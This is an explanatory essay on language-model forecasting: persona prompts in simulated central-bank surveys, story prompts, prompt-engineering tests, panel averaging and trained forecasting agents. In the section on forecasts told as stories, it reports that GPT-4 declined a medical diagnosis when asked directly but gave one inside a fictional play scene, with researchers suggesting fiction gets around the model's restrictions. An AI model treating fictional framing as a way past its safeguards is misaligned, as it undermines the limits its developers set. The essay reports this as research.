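In the largest experiment, GPT-4o answered the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Iadisernia and Camassa took their personas from PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million short descriptions of people. They searched it for terms related to monetary policy and deleted any description that named a real person, such as Mario Draghi, a former president of the bank. This left about 200,000 descriptions, or 43,000 after they removed near-duplicates. GPT-4o mini then selected the 2,368 that mentioned Europe, dealt seriously with monetary policy and were neutral in tone.

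GPT-4o answered as each of these personas in 50 quarterly rounds of the survey, from the start of 2013 to the middle of 2025. Each of the 118,400 responses contained forecasts of inflation, core inflation (which leaves out energy and food), growth and unemployment over several horizons. For comparison, the model also answered each round 100 times with no persona. The rest of the prompt was the same with or without a persona, and included the date, recent economic figures, the human panel's median forecasts from the previous round and the central bank's latest press statement.

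The personas made no measurable difference to accuracy. Average errors with and without them differed by 0.01 percentage points, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time if personas had no effect (p = 0.31). The gap is also too small to matter in practice, since the simulated panel's average errors ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 points, depending on the variable and horizon.

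The simulated panel was about as accurate as the human one. In the rounds up to 2023, the two had identical average errors in seven of 16 comparisons. The simulated panel did better on growth two years ahead (an average error of 0.6 points against 0.9) and worse on unemployment in the current year (0.2 against 0.1). GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it could have included the outcomes of many rounds, a problem discussed later. In the six rounds after that date, the simulated panel's accuracy did not clearly decline.

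The simulated forecasters agreed with one another far more than the human ones did. The table gives the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the forecasts in a typical round.

| Forecast | Simulated panel | Human panel |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| Inflation, long term | 0.009 | 0.210 |
| Growth, current year | 0.040 | 0.183 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 0.582 |

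A panel would have a standard deviation of 0.030 if nine in ten members gave the same number and the rest gave a number 0.1 points higher. Some of this small variation may be random, because the researchers ran GPT-4o at a setting that lets its answers vary even when the prompt stays the same.

The personas agreed most closely about long-term inflation, the forecast that the prompt probably constrained most. In the sample prompt for January 2013, the previous round's median forecast for 2017 was 2.0%, and the press statement described expectations as firmly anchored just below 2%. Iadisernia and Camassa suggest removing the press statements, past forecasts and economic data in turn in future experiments, to find out which determine the forecasts.

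The neutrality test had removed personas with opinions, so the result is weak evidence about strategic forecasters. One of the rejected personas was a technologist who thought that central banks manipulate financial markets. Deleting named individuals also removed the governors, politicians and famous pundits who have the strongest reasons to influence their audience. The remaining biographies mostly describe what someone studies. An interest in trade deficits doesn't give anyone a motive to publish a high or low inflation forecast, so such details unsurprisingly left the forecasts unchanged.

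### Real names in an American survey

Personas seemed to help in an earlier experiment. *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2024) imitated the Philadelphia Federal Reserve's survey, mainly with GPT-4o mini. The survey is anonymous, but the bank publicly thanks most participants by name. The researchers looked these people up and recorded their employers, job titles, degrees, universities and countries of origin, and whether they used Twitter. Each prompt included one person's name and details, the latest economic data, and the panel's median forecasts from the previous quarter.

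The simulated forecasts for 1999 to 2023 were often more accurate than the human ones. For growth and unemployment, the simulated panel's median beat the human median in 63% to 81% of the surveys, depending on the forecast horizon. In a small test on 2024, which came after the model's training data ended, the human median was often more accurate.

When Hansen and colleagues replaced the biographies with a generic instruction to act as a member of the panel, the average error rose by 14% for the current quarter and by 6% for four quarters ahead. Only five of the 44 comparisons behind these averages are statistically significant, so they are not clear evidence that personas help. Much of the rise also comes from one variable, real consumer spending, without which the averages are 11% and 3%. For consumer price inflation, removing the biographies made forecasts of the current quarter 10% more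 accurate and forecasts of the following year 2% less accurate, but neither change was significant. The two studies' results therefore differ less than their headline findings suggest.

Past median forecasts can't explain the remaining difference, because both prompts included them. They did matter in the American survey. Removing biographies and current data from the full prompt raised errors four quarters ahead by 6%, and removing the past forecasts as well raised them to 152% above the full prompt's. Most of that increase came from variables measured in dollars, such as government spending, for which the model no longer had a recent figure to start from. The error for inflation was only 13% higher than with the full prompt.

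Other differences between the studies could explain why biographies helped in one and not in the other. A real name and employer may lead the model to draw on training data about that person, which an anonymous description can't do. GPT-4o mini is a weaker model than GPT-4o and may rely more on hints in the prompt. The American survey covers variables that are harder to forecast than inflation, and its prompts did not include a central bank's press statement. No experiment has changed these features one at a time.

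The simulated American panel was sometimes less unanimous than the European one. For unemployment in the third quarter of 2008, the individual simulated forecasts were spread almost exactly like the human ones, though in other quarters the simulated and human panels differed widely. So a language model can produce a varied panel, at least for some questions.

After the 2008 financial crisis, when short-term interest rates were near zero, the human forecasters kept wrongly predicting that rates would rise within a year. The simulated forecasters predicted rates near zero until the Federal Reserve began raising them in 2015. The model's training data covered those years, so its predictions may reflect what happened. If they don't, giving the model real forecasters' names and past predictions was not enough to make it reproduce the direction of their errors.

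Many of the real forecasters worked for banks and investment firms that could gain or lose from what people expect. But the prompt said the forecast was anonymous, which left little reason to adjust it to impress clients. Hansen and colleagues did not test whether the personas of bank economists made forecasts that favoured their employers, or whether the forecasts changed if the prompt said they would appear under the person's name.

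### Personas with opinions

*Evidence on Inflation Expectations Formation Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 study by Ali Zarifhonarvar, provides evidence that a persona can change the direction of an economic forecast. According to Iadisernia and Camassa, Zarifhonarvar gave a model personas that differed in political orientation, background and social position. The model's inflation expectations showed the kind of partisan bias found in surveys of real people. It also tended to predict higher inflation than occurred, as people do.

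Forecasts can have a partisan bias even when the forecasters aren't trying to influence events. People who distrust the government may sincerely expect its policies to raise prices. Others may give a gloomy survey answer to express disapproval, without thinking it could affect inflation. A model that has learned either habit will make forecasts that lean in a predictable direction, but it won't have learned the habit from people trying to change the outcome.

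Still, the result differs sharply from that of the European survey, where personas had expertise but no opinions. It is closer to the result from the simulated rate-setting committees described earlier, in which copies of a model predicted more rate rises when researchers assigned them hawkish attitudes. An author's attitude may therefore affect a forecast more than an author's education or speciality does. This is an inference from separate experiments with different prompts, and partisan personas might have had less effect if the model had also received a page of current data and other people's forecasts.

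Asking a model to be someone can also give a different answer from asking it what that person would say. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared the two using 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked four models to answer as a person from a given country, and separately to predict how such a person would answer. They then measured how much closer each prompt brought the model to the country's real answers than a plain question in English did, on a scale where the greatest possible distance is 1.

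| Model | Answering as the person | Predicting the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

Asking for a prediction worked better than telling the model to be the person for three of the four models. All four are newer than the models in the economic experiments, though companies have since replaced some of them too. The questions were about values, not future events. If the same is true of forecasts, someone who wants to know what a governor will announce would do better to ask the model to predict the announcement than to tell it to be the governor. They could then ask separately what inflation will be, though it is conjecture that this would keep the governor's slant out of the inflation forecast.

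### Prompts that help and prompts that hurt

A persona is one of many things people add to prompts in the hope of better forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 such additions against a plain request for a probability. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability, on subjects such as elections, wars, the weather and share prices. All the questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

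The table shows some of the results. The last column gives how far the average forecast was from 50%, as a measure of boldness.

| Addition to the prompt | Change in Brier score | Distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 13.4 |
| Ask how many of 100 similar cases would end in the event | −0.014 | 15.2 |
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 | 15.9 |
| "You are a highly accurate superforecaster" | −0.001 | 17.1 |
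| Explain that a Brier score will measure accuracy | +0.006 | 14.8 |
| Promise a tip for bold forecasts | +0.006 | 16.0 |
| Start with a prior probability and update it by Bayes' rule | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Write five candidate answers, then choose the best | +0.033 | 17.5 |

In the main analysis, only the last two prompts had a statistically significant effect, and both made forecasts worse. Asking about similar past cases significantly improved forecasts only in a simpler analysis that didn't account for differences in question difficulty or model ability.

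Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records in forecasting tournaments. Telling a model that it was one made its forecasts bolder but no more accurate. The average forecast was 45.3% with or without the persona, so the persona did not make the models lean towards "yes" or "no" overall. Language models were presumably trained on a lot of text about superforecasters, but imitating their writing doesn't give a model their judgement or their research.

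The prompt offering a tip comes closest in the study to giving the models a motive. The tip was $100 for a forecast of 0% or 100% and fell by $2 for each percentage point closer to 50%, where it was zero. As worded, the reward depended on how bold the forecast was, not on whether it was right, much like the incentives that Tetlock thinks the media give pundits. The models' forecasts were 2.6 points bolder than with the plain request, but several prompts that offered no reward had a larger effect, so the tip may not have been the cause. The prompt also gave the models no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

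Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the instruction to use Bayes' rule failed because the models imitated the form of the calculation without reasoning through it. The instruction also produced the most extreme forecasts, possibly because the models may have overestimated the strength of each new piece of evidence.

In a second study, they combined the more promising additions, tried prompts from earlier research and from automatic prompt generators, and also tested two OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt improved accuracy significantly. One prompt, written by a human superforecaster for an earlier study, made accuracy worse by 0.023. That prompt asked the model to think of related events and give new odds assuming each had happened.

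The kind of persona may matter more in a specialised subject. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), a study of labour-market forecasts, found that models did better with practical personas, such as a human resources manager, than with speculative ones. It also tested combined personas, for example by adding a general researcher to an economist. The combinations had smaller errors than the specialist personas alone, but the general researcher alone did best. One explanation the paper offers is that an economist persona may lead the model to concentrate on narrow, specific facts.

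*FutureEval*, the prediction site Metaculus' 2026 account of its contests between forecasting programs, concludes that a prompt can't make a weaker model forecast as well as a leading one. Good supporting software was worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The winning programs also used about 1.7 research sources on average, compared with 1.0 for the others.

### What averaging removes

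One reason to simulate thousands of forecasters is that averaging many forecasts usually gives a more accurate one. If some forecasters guess too high and others too low, their errors partly cancel out, but averaging does not remove an error they all share.

Suppose that every member of a panel wants inflation to stay low and shades their forecast down by b points. Each also makes a random error with a standard deviation of s points, independent of everyone else's. The typical error of the average of n forecasts (the square root of its expected squared error) is then

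√(b² + s²/n)

The table uses a random error of 1 point and compares an honest panel with one whose members all lower their forecasts by half a point.

| Members of the panel | Typical error without shading | Typical error with shading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 2,368 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Adding members can make the honest panel's error arbitrarily small, but the slanted panel's error never falls below half a point. A large panel could make the slant more harmful, because its members' forecasts would cluster tightly around the wrong number and make it look well established.

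If only some members shade their forecasts, the result depends on whether the researcher takes the mean or the median. In the earlier example of a model that copies two authors, 30% of the forecasts were 3% and the rest were 4%, which gave a mean of 3.7%. The median, which is the middle forecast when they are put in order, would be 4%. If 60% of the forecasts were 3%, the mean would be 3.4% and the median 3%. The median therefore contains none of the slant when a minority of forecasts are shaded and all of it when a majority are.

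Both survey simulations were scored on the median forecast, which would not reveal a slant in a minority of personas. In the European simulation, the personas' forecasts were so close together that a large hidden slant is unlikely. If even one persona in ten had forecast inflation one percentage point below the rest, the standard deviation would have been 0.3, ten times what Iadisernia and Camassa found for the current year.

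The small spread also limits how much averaging can help. For any panel, the squared error of the mean equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. For example, if two people forecast 3% and 5% and inflation is 4.5%, their squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. The variance of their forecasts is 1, so their mean of 4% has a squared error of 0.25. In the European survey, the variance for current-year inflation was typically 0.027 among the human forecasters and 0.0009 among the personas. Averaging therefore reduced squared error about 30 times as much for the human panel, and 2,368 personas gave little more information than one.

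The members of a simulated panel share a model and its training text. In these surveys they also received the same figures and past forecasts, and in the European survey they received the same press statement, which may have been slanted. Different biographies give the model little reason to doubt any of this material.

Personas also failed to make models vary as much as people do in games described in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), where players had to either match or avoid one another's choices. The researchers gave the models 50 personas based on the age, sex, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants. The personas made the models' behaviour somewhat more human, but the models were still clearly worse than people at choosing differently from one another. A lack of incentive doesn't explain this, since the games rewarded them for differing.

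### Panels of different models

A panel can instead combine different models. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, a 2024 study by Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and others, found that a group of language models could match the accuracy of a human crowd. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are so old. One of its prompts told the model to act as a superforecaster. Schoenegger and colleagues included that longer persona in their 2025 tests, where it improved the Brier score by only 0.002, which was not significant. The persona therefore probably contributed little to the 2024 crowd's success.

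Larger crowds of models do not always forecast better. In the summer of 2026, Metaculus compared teams of bots (programs that use language models to answer forecasting questions) with a team of ten professional human forecasters. A score of zero means the two did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best bots scored −0.26 per question as a team, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

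Adding the other 264 bots to the best ten therefore introduced more error than it cancelled. Those bots may have been carelessly built or have used weak models, or they may have shared a bias that the best bots avoided. The scores don't show which. Many of the bots probably did share errors, since some came from the same developer. Metaculus itself ran 62 of the 173 bots in the spring tournament. Averaging can still help on a smaller scale, and most of the winning bots combined several forecasts of their own.

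Disagreement among models may not show which forecasts to distrust. In a related test, *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score the same company earnings calls on 13 measures. Calls that divided the models were not followed by more disagreement among financial analysts, larger errors in the analysts' forecasts, heavier trading or more volatile share prices. If the models had disagreed because the calls were ambiguous, analysts should have disagreed about them too, so the models seem to have disagreed largely because of their own peculiarities. Agreement among models would be no more reassuring if they had all learned the same slant from the same official statements.

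## Forecasts told as stories

In narrative prompting, people get a forecast from a language model indirectly, by asking for a scene set in the future in which a character looks back on events that haven't happened yet. The forecast is what the character says happened. Like a persona prompt, a narrative prompt gives the model a speaker, but it also adds an audience and a plot, and any of these could affect the forecast.

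In *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) give a medical example. They told GPT-4 about a headache and blood in the urine and asked what was wrong. GPT-4 declined to give a diagnosis and advised seeing a doctor. They then asked for a scene from a Tennessee Williams play in which a patient has similar symptoms, and the doctor in the scene suggested a urinary infection, kidney stones or possibly cancer.

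"Base" in their title means ChatGPT without extra tools or training. Both models they used had been through post-training, so neither was a base model in the usual sense.

### The Academy Awards

Pham and Cunningham asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about events in 2022. The main experiments took place between April and June 2023, and both models' training data then ended in September 2021. Two research assistants each gave every prompt to each model 50 times, for a total of 100 trials per prompt on each model. To check that the models had no access to later information, Pham and Cunningham also asked for the 2022 college basketball champion, winning lottery numbers and the highest-grossing films of early 2022. Both models failed to answer these questions correctly, with or without a story.

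For the March 2022 Academy Awards, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television and the presenter announces the winner. The table shows how often each model named the real winner.

| Award | Winner | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
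| Supporting Actor | Troy Kotsur | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | Will Smith | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting Actress | Ariana DeBose | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | Jessica Chastain | 0% | 0% | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | *CODA* | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

A random guess would be right 20% of the time for the acting awards, which had five nominees each, and 10% of the time for Best Picture, which had ten.

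### How much came from fewer refusals

The direct prompts did badly partly because the models often didn't give a single answer. Asked directly about Best Actor, GPT-4 named only Smith 19 times, only Denzel Washington seven times, and several people 26 times. It made no prediction the other 48 times. It named Smith in 19 of the 26 answers that named one person, or 73%. If it had always named one person, in the same proportions, its accuracy would have been 73% instead of 19%. That increase would account for 54 of the 78 percentage points by which the story prompt improved on the direct one.

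For Supporting Actor, 34% of GPT-4's direct answers were refusals or lists of several people, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that figure applies to each kind or to both together. Kotsur's share of the definite answers was 78% if it applies to each and 38% if it applies to both together. Another weakness of the story result is that Kotsur's name came first in an otherwise alphabetical list. This could have been a hint, because lists compiled after an award often put the winner first. However, GPT-3.5 was given the same list and chose J. K. Simmons in 83% of its stories.

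Much of the remaining improvement could come from stories turning a preference into a certainty. A model that leans towards Smith and always writes the ending it finds most likely will be right every time if Smith wins. The same habit makes forecasts worse when the favourite loses, as with GPT-3.5 and Simmons, whom it had named in only 21% of its direct answers. This doesn't explain Best Actress, where GPT-4's direct answers favoured Kristen Stewart and put Chastain third, but its stories favoured Chastain.

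Pham and Cunningham repeated the tests in May 2024 with updated models. GPT-3.5's training data now ended in January 2022, still before the ceremony, and its direct answers had become about as accurate as its stories. Both named Smith every time, and they named Chastain 52% and 53% of the time. This is good evidence that stories had helped GPT-3.5 mainly by getting it to choose a winner.

GPT-4 had the results in its training data by then, so it was not forecasting. Even so, it named *CODA* in only 2% of its direct answers but in every story. Asking for a story can therefore change a model's answer even when the model has already learned the right one.

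### Jerome Powell's speech

The inflation experiment is more relevant to strategic forecasts, because one of the characters was a central banker. When asked directly, neither model gave a forecast of inflation or unemployment in any trial, so there are no direct forecasts to compare with the stories.

In one story, an unnamed economist lectures undergraduates about the Phillips curve (the idea that inflation tends to be high when unemployment is low) and recites the inflation and unemployment rates for each month from September 2021 to June 2022. In another, Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gives a speech in October 2022 and recites the rates from September 2021 to August 2022. A third version adds to the Powell prompt that Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and that the United States and Europe are leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas.

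Pham and Cunningham compared the figures with an inflation series from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and with the University of Michigan's survey of how much inflation consumers expect. The professor did poorly. The range of GPT-4's answers included the Cleveland figure in only four months and the Michigan figure in eight, mostly as an extreme outlier.

The range of answers from GPT-4's Powell included the Michigan figure in every month, but the Cleveland figure was an outlier in eight months. The range was also very wide. For October 2021, the middle 90% of the answers ran from 2.5% to 6.25%. Even when a range that wide includes the right figure, it may not be much use to someone who asks once and gets a single number.

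The range was about as wide for the first month as for the eleventh. Someone who had seen the August 2021 figures should have been much surer about October 2021 than about the following summer. The model may therefore have been writing numbers that sounded right for a speech rather than projecting from the latest data.

The unemployment forecasts were more accurate. The median figure that GPT-4 had Powell give followed the real fall over the year, and the range of figures included the true rate in every month.

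Mentioning the invasion made GPT-4's inflation forecasts lower and less accurate, although an oil embargo would normally lead a forecaster to expect higher prices. Its median fell below both the Cleveland and the Michigan figures. Its unemployment forecasts, if anything, also got worse.

### Why the figures fell

Pham and Cunningham call GPT-4's response to the invasion puzzling and don't offer a specific cause, but they do suggest why stories work at all. They suspect that OpenAI discouraged ChatGPT from making predictions because its rules restricted uses such as unreviewed financial advice and gambling, and that fiction gets around this. Cunningham gives a similar account in the abstract of a talk, where he describes the model as re-enacting a scene in which the events have already happened. Pham and Cunningham also consider whether storytelling itself might improve predictions, but they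 call this speculation because both models came from OpenAI and may have had the same restrictions.

The figures could be lower because the model was imitating a central banker's motives. A central banker who wants people to expect low inflation has a reason to play down an oil shock, and a model trained on many central bankers' speeches might do the same. However, Powell is mostly reciting past figures in the story. His audience could have looked them up by October 2022, so misstating them would not have reassured anyone. A wish to reassure would be more likely to affect his outlook for future inflation. The prompt asked for that too, but Pham and Cunningham report only the monthly figures. A model might still copy an official's reassuring habits where they serve no purpose, as in the earlier example of a private forecast.

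GPT-3.5's figures fit a storytelling convention better than an attempt to play down the invasion. When its prompt mentioned the invasion, Powell's median inflation figure was lower and flat at first, then jumped in March 2022. A writer might lower the figures for the months before the invasion and raise them afterwards because a shock makes a better story after a period of calm, but someone playing down the invasion would have had no reason to do so. GPT-4's figures are harder to interpret, as they showed no effect in the month of the invasion and shifted the month after.

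Post-training could also have made the models less likely to give alarming numbers, whoever the speaker was. Testing this would require a base model, or at least models with different post-training.

It is hard to tell whether the drop was due to chance, because Pham and Cunningham report no significance test and describe the medians only as "somewhat lower". If the spread for October 2021 was typical and roughly bell-shaped, the medians of two sets of 100 speeches from the same prompt would typically differ by about 0.2 percentage points. A much larger drop would be unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment used only one wording for each version of the prompt, and mentioning the invasion in another way might have had a different effect on the figures.

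The choice of inflation measure also makes the results harder to interpret. In May 2024, when GPT-4's training data included the real figures, its imitation of Powell gave the correct unemployment rate in every trial but got inflation wrong. Pham and Cunningham suggest that this is because there are several common measures of inflation and usually only one of unemployment. The Federal Reserve's target uses the price index for personal consumption expenditures, which usually shows lower inflation than the better-known consumer price index. A model imitating Powell could therefore give lower figures by using his preferred measure. That wouldn't explain why mentioning the invasion lowered them further, since Powell was the speaker in both versions.

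The results are therefore some evidence against the explanation that GPT-3.5 was imitating a reassuring Powell, but all four explanations remain possible for GPT-4. Comparing Powell with the professor doesn't help, because the two prompts also differed in topic and date. An economist lecturing on the Phillips curve has a reason to choose numbers that illustrate the curve, whatever they believe about inflation.

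### When models answer direct questions

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested story prompts on models that also made forecasts when asked directly. Twelve models answered 334 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus about the summer of 2024, and another 130 about that autumn. For each question, the story prompt and the direct prompt included the same summaries of news articles. Each model answered five times, and Lu scored the median forecast.

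The direct prompt told the model to act as a superforecaster, start from how often similar events happen, and weigh the arguments on each side. The story prompt asked for a film script set after the event's deadline, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss whether the event happened and what probability their models had given it. The table gives Brier scores for six of the models (lower is better).

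| Model | Direct, 334 questions | Story, 334 questions | Direct, 130 questions | Story, 130 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 | 0.138 | 0.154 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.169 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.213 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.181 | 0.235 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 | 0.193 | 0.190 |

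Stories made the scores worse for 11 of the 12 models on the larger set and for 10 of the 12 on the smaller one. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but most are in the same direction.

Lu's two prompts differed in more than the story. The script had to be under 150 words, which left little room for written reasoning, while the direct prompt asked for a careful argument. This limit should matter less for o3, which reasons before it writes its answer, but o3 also did worse with stories.

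The script prompt also said that the forecasters were "NEVER wrong" and that their probabilities should reflect what had really happened. Lu added the strong wording because, without it, the two forecasters in some scripts admitted a mistake and sighed that such is life. With that wording, the model has to choose an ending and then give a probability that suits it.

Suppose a model's evidence supports a 70% chance. Reporting 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21. If the model instead writes scripts, 70% of them might have the event happening and experts forecasting it at 95%, while the rest have it not happening and experts forecasting it at 5%. A single script then has an expected score of 0.38, which is worse than always answering 50%. The median of five scripts does little better, at 0.33, because it is still always 95% or 5%. Averaging many scripts would give 68% and nearly restore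 the score of 0.21.

Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were exceptions. With the story prompt, their forecasts were too cautious, giving about a 50% chance to events that happened 80% of the time.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Pham and Cunningham mostly compared stories with refusals, while Lu compared them with actual forecasts. The awards test covered only five awards from a single ceremony. It counted only whether the model named the winner, so it did not penalise overconfidence as the Brier score does. Lu's 464 questions are much better evidence about accuracy, and they give no reason to ask for a story when a model will answer a direct question.

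### What a plot adds

Writers choose endings partly because they make good stories. An unlikely event can therefore be common in fiction, and a model that has learned from fiction may write it too often. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, and a writer is five times as keen to tell a story in which it fails as one in which it survives. If the model weights each ending by both its probability and its appeal, the bank fails in

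(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1) = 36%

of its stories. The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured this bias in forecasts.

Plots also tend to link events by cause and effect. For example, an embargo raises oil prices, inflation follows, the central bank raises interest rates and a recession begins. If the embargo has happened and each later step has a 70% chance given the one before, the whole sequence has a chance of 0.7⁴, or 24%. A scene that includes every step may seem more believable than one in which the sequence stops halfway, even though the full sequence probably won't happen.

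Forecasts told as stories may also favour familiar names. In its stories, GPT-3.5 wrongly favoured Simmons and Olivia Colman, who had both won Academy Awards before. When asked directly about Best Actress, it had favoured Stewart, who had never won one. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two awards and a past winner can be a reasonable guess.

When a model tells a forecast as a story, a bias toward dramatic plots can look like an attempt to influence events. A model that predicts a bank failure because it is dramatic gives the same frightening forecast as one imitating a short seller who would profit from the failure. Changing the speaker to a regulator should help distinguish the two, because a bias toward drama would affect both speakers' forecasts, while an imitated motive would change with the speaker.

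One way to limit the bias is to ask for a story about each outcome. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt that told models to imagine that the event had definitely happened and explain how, then do the same for the event not happening, before giving a probability. It improved the Brier score by 0.008 over a plain request, while a prompt based on a simulated dialogue made the score worse by 0.009. Neither difference was statistically significant in the main analysis. Both prompts also asked for a forecast directly, so comparing them doesn't test what happens when the probability is only something a character says in a story.

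## What remains of the imitated author after training on outcomes

The most accurate forecasting systems no longer depend on a single prompt asking for a persona or a story. Their developers start with an assistant model, give it search tools, have it work through each question several times and combine the answers. Some also train the model on questions that have already resolved and reward accurate forecasts. This training might remove all the habits the model learned from pundits and central bankers, or only those that make its forecasts worse.

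### How forecasting systems work

Most of these systems use a scaffold. Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes this as a program that leads a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude through a long research process, with prompts, tools and advice about when to create helper agents.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a typical forecasting system. At each of up to ten steps, the model writes down a probability, the main evidence for and against, and any open questions. It then searches the web, reads a page, fetches data or submits its forecast. The system repeats this process five times and combines the probabilities. On 400 test cases from ForecastBench, it scored 3.4 points higher than forecasts taken directly from prediction market prices and historical frequencies. On this scale, perfect forecasts score 100 and always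 answering 50% scores 50.

Traders on a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. Murphy put this price in the prompt for market questions, which made the forecasts substantially more accurate. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) found that every model tested moved close to the market price when it could see the price, and that none reliably beat the market. Much of a system's accuracy can therefore come from copying a crowd, whatever authors it learned from in pre-training.

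### Training a forecaster on the news

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small model, OpenForecaster-8B, on questions made from about 248,000 news articles. Outlets such as CNN, Forbes and the Hindustan Times published the articles between June 2023 and April 2025. A language model wrote up to three questions about each article, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. A second model rejected unclear questions and rewrote those that gave away the answer. About 52,000 questions remained, and the researchers added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

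For each question, the model being trained received up to five passages from news articles published at least a month before the answer was due. It reasoned about the question, then gave a short answer and a probability q that the answer was right. Another model checked the answer against the real one. The reward was

1 + 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

The first 1 is a bonus for being right, and the rest is a version of the Brier score. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model's expected reward is highest when it states q = p, which gives p + p². Without the bonus it would be p², so a guess with a 10% chance of being right would earn 0.01 instead of 0.11. A model trained without the bonus gained so little reward from guessing that it answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained with it. A model rewarded only for right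 answers became so overconfident that it would have scored better by always stating a probability of zero.

The model answered each question several times during training. An algorithm called GRPO compared each answer's reward with the average for that question, then made the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely.

Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster-8B on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, using five news outlets that were not in the training set. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model about 15 times its size. The same training raised the accuracy of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points. These models are now old, but researchers still use the method.

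Afifi and colleagues also trained the model to do its own research, using 2,113 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Its calibration error, the typical gap between stated probabilities and how often events happened, fell by 31%, and it made 2.25 searches per question instead of 3.8. With market prices hidden, its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.254, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market scored 0.189.

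Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, had a model research and forecast each event at several dates before its outcome was known. They divide a forecaster's lost accuracy into an information gap, which comes from missing relevant evidence, and a reporting gap, which comes from drawing the wrong probability from the evidence found. Training raised the share of events for which the model favoured the right outcome from 41.6% to 50.5%, and tests that swapped evidence between models showed that both gaps had narrowed.

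### Accuracy in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Wilson reports that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 93.5% of the time. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

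In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

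*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, objects that many of the market questions need only a database to answer, and that nobody has established whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly combine market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the comparison.

People and AI systems also compete in the Metaculus Cup. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026. In late August, during the summer contest, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes these as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests. In November, Alexander estimated in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

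### Reasoning or imitation

de Neufville, who works with Preseen, argues that forecasting agents are "no longer just roleplaying" but reason through questions as a skilled human would. A year earlier, de Neufville had thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. Preseen's agent has since read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another about the Pope's travels. An imitation of a typical columnist would be unlikely to do either.

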